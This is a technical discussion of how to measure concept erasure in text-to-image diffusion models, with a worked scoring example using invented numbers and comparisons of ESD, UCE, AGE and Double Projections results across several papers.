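A small random sample gives a poor estimate of the classifier's sensitivity after a successful edit, because few of the images still show the object. Wei and colleagues labelled 50 images per object and method. If 10% of those still show the target, only five images are left for estimating sensitivity. If the classifier detects the target in four of the five, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%.

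It is more efficient to divide the edited model's test images by whether the classifier reported the target. For a test with 500 images, a reasonable plan is to label every image in which it did (or a random 200 if there are more) and a random 200 of the others, to find targets the classifier missed. If none of the 200 others shows the target, the tester can put the miss rate among images with no reported target below about 1.5%. With only 50 labeled, the limit would be 5.8%.

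Two people should label each image separately, without knowing the classifier's prediction or the erasure method, and a third should settle disagreements. Mixing the two groups at random keeps the order of the images from revealing the prediction. At five seconds per image, 260 images take each person about 22 minutes.

The testers should write the rule for borderline cases before anyone sees the edited images. For example, an object could count as present if someone who hadn't read the prompt would name it. The labellers can mark half-removed objects as "partial", so the testers can report the result with and without those images.

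### A complete scoring sheet

Suppose a tester has erased "cassette player" and generates 500 images from the prompt "an image of a cassette player", with new starting noise for each. All the numbers here are invented. The classifier's first guesses are:

| First guess | Images |
|---|---|
| radio | 171 |
| loudspeaker | 88 |
| carton | 62 |
| tape player | 46 |
| cassette player | 14 |
| all other labels | 119 |

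The tester decided in advance to merge "cassette player" and "tape player", which gives 60 hits, or 12.0%, compared with 2.8% without merging. "Cassette player" is among the top five guesses for 118 images, or 23.6%.

Two people then label all 60 hits and a random 200 of the remaining 440 images:

| Group | Labelled | Clearly present | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60 | 45 | 6 | 9 |
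| Other images | 200 | 2 | 2 | 196 |

The rule counts partial objects as present, so 51 of the hits and four of the 200 other images show a cassette player. Scaling the four up to all 440 gives 8.8, and the estimated true rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{51 + 440 \times \frac{4}{200}}{500} = \frac{59.8}{500} \approx 12.0\%.$$

If partial objects don't count, the rate is 9.9%. The nine false alarms are images of radios without a cassette slot. There are at least 58 extra Top-5 hits, but only about nine of the images outside the 60 hits show the object, so most of the extra hits must be false alarms too.

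The sensitivity is $51/59.8 \approx 85\%$, and the false-positive rate is $9/440.2 \approx 2\%$. Calculating the sensitivity from the labelled images alone would give $51/55 \approx 93\%$, which is too high because the tester labelled every hit but fewer than half of the other images.

Putting these error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 12.0% again because the rates and the earlier estimate come from the same labels. The formula becomes useful if the tester generates another 5,000 images with the same edited model and prompt and doesn't want to label them.

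For the interval, let $h = 60/500$ be the share of hits and $b = 4/200$ the share of the other labelled images that show the object. The variance is approximately

$$\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{500} + (1-h)^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{200}\left(1 - \frac{200}{440}\right) \approx 0.000252.$$

The fraction with denominator 500 accounts for random variation in the images, and the rest accounts for labelling only 200 of the 440. The standard deviation is 1.6 points, so the 95% interval is about 8.8% to 15.1%. Labelling 260 images at random and ignoring the classifier would have given a margin of error of 3.9 points instead of 3.1, so the classifier helps modestly.

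The tester also needs a baseline and a check for damage to other classes. With the same prompt and noise, the unedited model gets 400 hits out of 500. People find a cassette player in 95 of 100 random images from that model (interval 89% to 98%). For the other nine Imagenette classes, with 100 images each, the classifier finds the right object in 774 images before the edit and 738 after it, a drop from 86.0% to 82.0%.

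Because both models start from the same noise, the tester can compare the images in pairs. The edit turned 70 correct images into incorrect ones and 34 incorrect images into correct ones. The standard error of the drop is

$$\frac{\sqrt{70 + 34 - (70-34)^2/900}}{900} \approx 1.1 \text{ points},$$

so the drop of 4.0 points has an interval of 1.8 to 6.2. Treating the two sets as unrelated would have given 0.6 to 7.4.

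The tester can report that, with this prompt, the edit reduced the share of images showing a cassette player from 95% (89% to 98%) to 12% (9% to 15%), or to 10% if partial objects are not counted. Uncorrected accuracy on the other nine classes fell by 4 percentage points (2 to 6).

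## The same methods under different scoring

Between 2023 and 2026, four papers measured how well ESD removes the Imagenette objects, or nearly the same ten, and their average erased accuracies range from 0.5% to 12.6%. AGE removes more than ESD in one paper and less in another. Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how the papers trained their edited models, though they also don't all use the same labels or count the same number of guesses.

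### Five methods scored with merged labels

Zhang and colleagues compared ESD, ConceptPrune, AGE, UCE and their own method, Double Projections, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased the ten Imagenette classes one at a time, counted only the ResNet-50's top prediction, and merged near-identical category names. The table gives accuracy on each erased class in per cent, and the last row gives the average drop in accuracy on the nine retained classes in percentage points. Lower is better for every edited model.

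| Target | Unedited | ESD | ConceptPrune | AGE | UCE | Double Projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 78.0 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Chain saw | 80.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Church | 84.0 | 4.0 | 24.6 | 16.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gas pump | 77.0 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Tench | 73.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Garbage truck | 78.0 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
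| English springer | 95.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Golf ball | 99.0 | 6.3 | 21.3 | 6.0 | 56.0 | 0.0 |
| Parachute | 95.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| French horn | 100.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Mean** | 85.9 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| **Loss on other classes** | – | 19.5 | 32.5 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 2.4 |

Double Projections has by far the lowest mean. The other four means are within four points of each other, but the results behind them are very different. UCE removed six objects completely but left golf balls recognisable in 56% of the pictures, which accounts for 5.6 of its 7.8 points. ConceptPrune's mean comes mostly from churches and golf balls. AGE left five objects recognisable in more than 10% of the pictures, with cassette players the worst at 24%.

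Ranking the methods by median instead of mean changes the order. UCE, which was fourth by the mean, ties with Double Projections at zero, followed by ConceptPrune at 1.0%, ESD at 4.4% and AGE at 9.0%.

ConceptPrune had the second-lowest mean accuracy on the erased classes but reduced accuracy on the other classes the most. UCE's effect on the other classes depended heavily on the target. Their accuracy fell by 20.8 points when UCE erased the cassette player and by 15.1 when it erased the church, but by less than one point when it erased chain saws, garbage trucks or English springers.

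The test of retained classes probably favours Double Projections and UCE, because both take a list of concepts to protect and ESD does not. The nine retained classes appear to be on that list, since Zhang and colleagues tested seven other classes separately to see how well preservation extends beyond it.

### Why UCE failed on golf balls

Zhang and colleagues trace UCE's two worst results to its official code, which edits only the last word of a multi-word target name. They had set UCE to replace "golf ball" with "sphere", so it redirected "ball" and left "golf" unchanged. The prompt then worked like "golf sphere", and the model kept generating golf balls. Similarly, "cassette player" became something like "cassette box".

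This explanation fits most of the other two-word names. In "French horn" and "chain saw", most of the meaning comes from the last word, and UCE removed both objects completely.

To test the explanation, they had UCE edit every word of the object's name. They report in their appendix that the score for golf balls then fell from 12.0% to 2.0%, and that the loss on other classes shrank from 20.8 to 16.2 points. But in their main results, 12.0% and 20.8 points are the figures for the cassette player, and the golf ball's are 56.0% and 6.2 points. They probably tested cassette players and named the wrong object in the appendix. If so, the test supports their explanation of the much larger golf ball failure only by analogy.

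Double Projections also replaced golf balls with the word "sphere" and scored 0%, which suggests that the classifier is not at fault. ImageNet has no class for plain spheres, so a ResNet-50 might label any pale sphere "golf ball", but if it labelled every sphere that way, Double Projections would have scored high too.

Merged labels don't explain the golf balls either. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested UCE on the same ten classes. They evidently used separate labels, because the unedited model scored only 6.75% on cassette players. They still found golf balls in 68.5% of the pictures from the model edited with UCE.

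For cassette players, though, the labels probably did matter. UCE scored 0% in that earlier test and 12.0% with merged labels. The 12.0% is about 15% of the unedited model's 78.0%, and the same share of 6.75% would be only about 1%, which is hard to tell from zero. Unlike the golf ball failure, which is visible with either set of labels, the cassette player failure may be visible only after merging.

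The flaw in the code also affects the comparison between UCE and Double Projections. With every word edited, UCE scored 2.0% on cassette players, the same as Double Projections. If the correction worked as well for golf balls, UCE's mean would fall from 7.8% to about 1.4%, and most of the gap in erased accuracy would disappear. The gap in preservation would remain, because the corrected UCE still lost 16.2 points on the other classes, compared with 3.3 for Double Projections.

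### The results on FLUX

Zhang and colleagues tested only UCE and Double Projections on FLUX. They left out ESD because it changes the model's noise predictions, and FLUX predicts a different quantity. UCE reduced mean erased accuracy from 90.6% to 23.9%. The paper reports 1.0% for Double Projections, although the method's ten scores average 1.3%.

UCE again either removed an object or largely failed. Its score was zero for five objects, but 76% for golf balls, 73% for gas pumps, 63% for churches and 21% for garbage trucks. The code's handling of the last word may explain the score for gas pumps, because the chosen replacement was "dispenser" and a gas dispenser is a gas pump. It can't explain the score for churches, since "church" is a single word.

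The paper's text misstates UCE's average loss on the other classes, which the table gives as 2.2%. The text compares Double Projections' loss of 0.6% to "UCE's 23.9%", but 23.9% is UCE's erased accuracy. The real difference is 1.6 points. UCE did little damage to FLUX, and its main problem there was failing to remove several of the objects.

Both methods preserved other classes better on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to where they made the edit. In Stable Diffusion, they edited the attention layers, which receive each word's vector after the encoder has added information about the word's position and the surrounding words. The vectors in a real prompt therefore differ slightly from those on the protected list. In FLUX, they edited the vectors for individual words before the encoder added this information.

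The choice of retained classes may also affect the results. When UCE erased the cassette player from FLUX, scores fell by 2.0 points on average for the usual nine retained classes, but by 4.4 for seven classes outside the usual ten, including coffee mugs, airliners and volleyballs. With Double Projections, scores fell by about half a point on both sets. Volleyballs accounted for 13 of the 31 points lost in total across the seven classes with UCE, and the unedited model scored only 39% on them.

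A comparison using LPIPS, which needs no category labels, gave a similar result. LPIPS uses the features of an image network to measure how different two pictures look. For non-target objects on FLUX, the average difference between pictures before and after the edit was 0.118 for UCE and 0.058 for Double Projections. UCE did better on only one of the ten objects, the tench. The advantage of Double Projections in preserving non-target objects therefore doesn't depend on how the classifier divides up its categories.

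### ESD in four papers

The next table compares ESD's erased accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4 across the four papers. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Labels | Unedited model | After ESD | Churches after ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues, 2023 | separate | 78.2 | 12.6 | 54.2 |
| Liu and Zhang, 2025 | separate | 74.9 | 0.48 | 4.75 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2025, ESD-u | separate | 78.0 | 1.0 | at most 10 |
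| Lu and colleagues, 2025, ESD-x | separate | 78.0 | 3.6 | at most 36 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | merged | 85.9 | 7.2 | 4.0 |

The two upper limits follow from the averages. If ten objects average 1.0%, their scores add up to 10%, so churches can't exceed that.

The tests differ in several ways:

- **Classes.** Lu and colleagues used an airliner in place of the gas pump. The others used all ten Imagenette classes.
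- **Training.** Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-u for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. Lu and colleagues used 200 steps at twice that rate, for both ESD-u and ESD-x, which retrains only the cross-attention layers.
- **Prompts.** Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 pictures per class from one sentence. Lu and colleagues used 100 prompts for each object, and Zhang and colleagues generated ten pictures from each prompt.
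- **Scoring.** All the figures appear to count only the first guess, but Zhang and colleagues merged labels.

The three papers with separate labels have similar baselines, which suggests that they scored their images in much the same way. Yet ESD's average ranges from 0.48% to 12.6% across them. The result with merged labels, 7.2%, falls inside that range, so merging can't be the main reason the papers disagree.

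The score for churches fell from 54.2% in the 2023 test to 4.0% in the 2026 test, probably because the edited model in the later test drew far fewer recognisable churches. The labels are an even less likely explanation here, because merging the target's label with others can only raise erased accuracy on a fixed set of pictures. The drop is also too large to be due to chance.

The figure for cassette players rose from 0.6% to 20.5%, the direction expected from merging. That rise, probably due to scoring, added 2.0 points to ESD's ten-class average. A much larger fall for churches, which had some other cause, lowered the average by 5.0 points. Overall, the average fell by about five points.

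The number of training steps doesn't seem to explain the difference. Lu and colleagues trained ESD-u for a fifth as many steps as Gandikota and colleagues, at only twice the learning rate. Less training should leave more churches, but they found churches in at most 10% of the pictures. The cause may be another setting or the version of the training code.

Liu and Zhang's paper and the one by Zhang and colleagues are the easiest to compare because they share two authors and use the same ten classes, generator and type of classifier. But ESD averaged 0.48% in the first and 7.2% in the second. If merging affected only the cassette player, as the baselines suggest, it accounts for at most 2.1 percentage points of the difference.

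The unedited model scored 78.75% on garbage trucks in one paper and 78.0% in the other, so the labels evidently made little difference for this class. But after the ESD edit, the model scored 0% in the first paper and 20.5% in the second. UCE's scores differed in the opposite direction, with 11.0% in the first paper and 0% in the second.

Scores for single objects can vary this much even when the same group does the scoring. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ESD's mean hardly changed, from 7.2% to 7.4%, but its score for churches rose from 4.0% to 25.0% and its score for garbage trucks fell from 20.5% to 1.0%. On average, an object's score moved 7.1 points up or down, about as much as the mean. A 20-point gap between two papers on one object is therefore weak evidence that their scoring differed.

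A fifth paper, *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that differ even more. *ActErase* tested four of the ten classes, using a ResNet-50 to classify 500 pictures per class. ESD scored 52.5% on churches and 40.6% on tench, and averaged 29.3% over the four classes. Zhang and colleagues' figures for the same classes and generator average 7.0%. UCE scored 68.3% on tench in one test and 0% in the other.

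Sun and colleagues call their measure an attack success rate. They may calculate it relative to the unedited model, since one method scores exactly 100% on classes it was supposed to keep, which is higher than unedited models usually score. But dividing by a baseline can't turn a score of zero into 40% or 68%. Merging labels can't explain the gap either, because the test with merged labels has the lower scores. Either the edited models or the prompts must have differed.

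### AGE and ESD change places

Bui and colleagues' own method, AGE, removed more than ESD in their main test but less than ESD in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The table shows all the results converted to erased accuracy in per cent, so lower is better.

| Test | Classes erased at once | What counts as a hit | ESD | AGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5 | first guess | 4.5 | 1.9 |
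| Same pictures | 5 | first five | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Bui and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5 | first guess | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Bui and colleagues, NetFive | 25 | first guess | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1 | first guess, merged labels | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1 | first guess, merged labels | 7.4 | 7.5 |

The number of guesses doesn't explain the change, because AGE beat ESD on the same pictures under both counts. The merged labels don't explain it either. With separate labels, both methods would probably have scored lower on cassette players. In the best case for AGE, separate labels would remove all of its cassette player hits and none of ESD's, and AGE's mean would fall from 9.6% to 7.2%, the same as ESD's.

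The number of classes erased at once is a more promising explanation, but AGE is ahead with five classes and behind with one or 25. Even with five, AGE isn't always ahead. In the five-object test by Pham and colleagues, it removed less than ESD when the prompts contained only the objects' names.

AGE's list of possible replacements could matter more. Across the four lists that Bui and colleagues tried, AGE's erased accuracy on the first guess ranged from 2.9% to 16.4%. The 9.6% in the later test is within that range, so a different list would be enough to put AGE behind ESD.

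The results of Double Projections also depend on the replacement it uses. Under the same scoring on FLUX, it left churches in 12% of the pictures when the replacement was "factory" and in 3% when the replacement combined "factory" and "tower".

Researchers who test their own method usually know which settings suit it, and they may run the other methods with default settings. This can affect the results even when everyone acts in good faith. Zhang and colleagues found the problem with UCE's last-word edit, but the UCE scores in their main comparison still come from the uncorrected code. A test of Double Projections by another group would be better evidence of how it compares.

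The results for retained classes are more consistent. AGE lost fewer points than ESD in all of these tests, though the gap varied a lot. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AGE lost 4.4 points and ESD lost 36.8 in the test by Bui and colleagues, while AGE lost 5.6 and ESD lost 19.5 in the test by Zhang and colleagues. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AGE lost 19.3 points and ESD lost 28.2.

UCE's loss on retained classes differed far more, at 54.6 points in Bui and colleagues' test and 6.7 in Zhang and colleagues' test, probably because UCE does more damage when it has more targets to erase.

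### Scoring the same pictures twice

Zhang and colleagues changed the AGE paper's scoring by merging the labels and dropping the Top-5 count. They also trained new edited models, erased one class at a time and generated new pictures. Because so much changed at once, comparing their figures with older ones can't isolate the effect of scoring.

The way to isolate it is to keep the pictures fixed and change only the rule. Let $A(I, s)$ be the erased accuracy of a set of pictures $I$ under scoring rule $s$. If an old test used $I_1$ and $s_1$ and a new one used $I_2$ and $s_2$, the difference between them is

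$$A(I_2,s_2)-A(I_1,s_1)=\big[A(I_1,s_2)-A(I_1,s_1)\big]+\big[A(I_2,s_2)-A(I_1,s_2)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new rule on the old pictures, and the second is the effect of the new pictures under the new rule. Changing the pictures first and the rule second may give a different split, because merging labels, for example, matters more in a set with many pictures that still show cassette players. It would be best to report both splits.

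Comparing the same methods under different scoring rules requires little more than good record-keeping. Testing five methods on ten targets, with 500 pictures for each combination, produces 25,000 pictures. Saving the classifier's 1,000 scores for each picture would take about 100 megabytes. Anyone with those scores could compute Top-1 and Top-5 accuracy, with or without merged labels. Trying another classifier would require the pictures themselves, and deciding which rule is most accurate would require people to label some of them.

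The tester could then run a second experiment to look for the cause of the remaining differences. They would train ESD with the 2023 settings and with those of a later paper, generate pictures from the same prompts and starting noise, and score them all by one rule. They could start with churches, because 100 pictures per model would be plenty to detect a gap of 50 points. If the gap didn't appear, they would change the prompts next.

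Parts of the first experiment have already been done. Bui and colleagues scored the same pictures by the classifier's first guess and by its first five guesses, and Xiahou and colleagues scored the same pictures with two classifiers. Neither group compared merged labels with separate ones.

Counting five guesses instead of one raised ESD's average on these ten objects by 6.6 points in one test, and merging labels raised it by at most 2.1 points in another. The averages in the three papers that used separate labels and only the first guess differ by up to 12.1 points.
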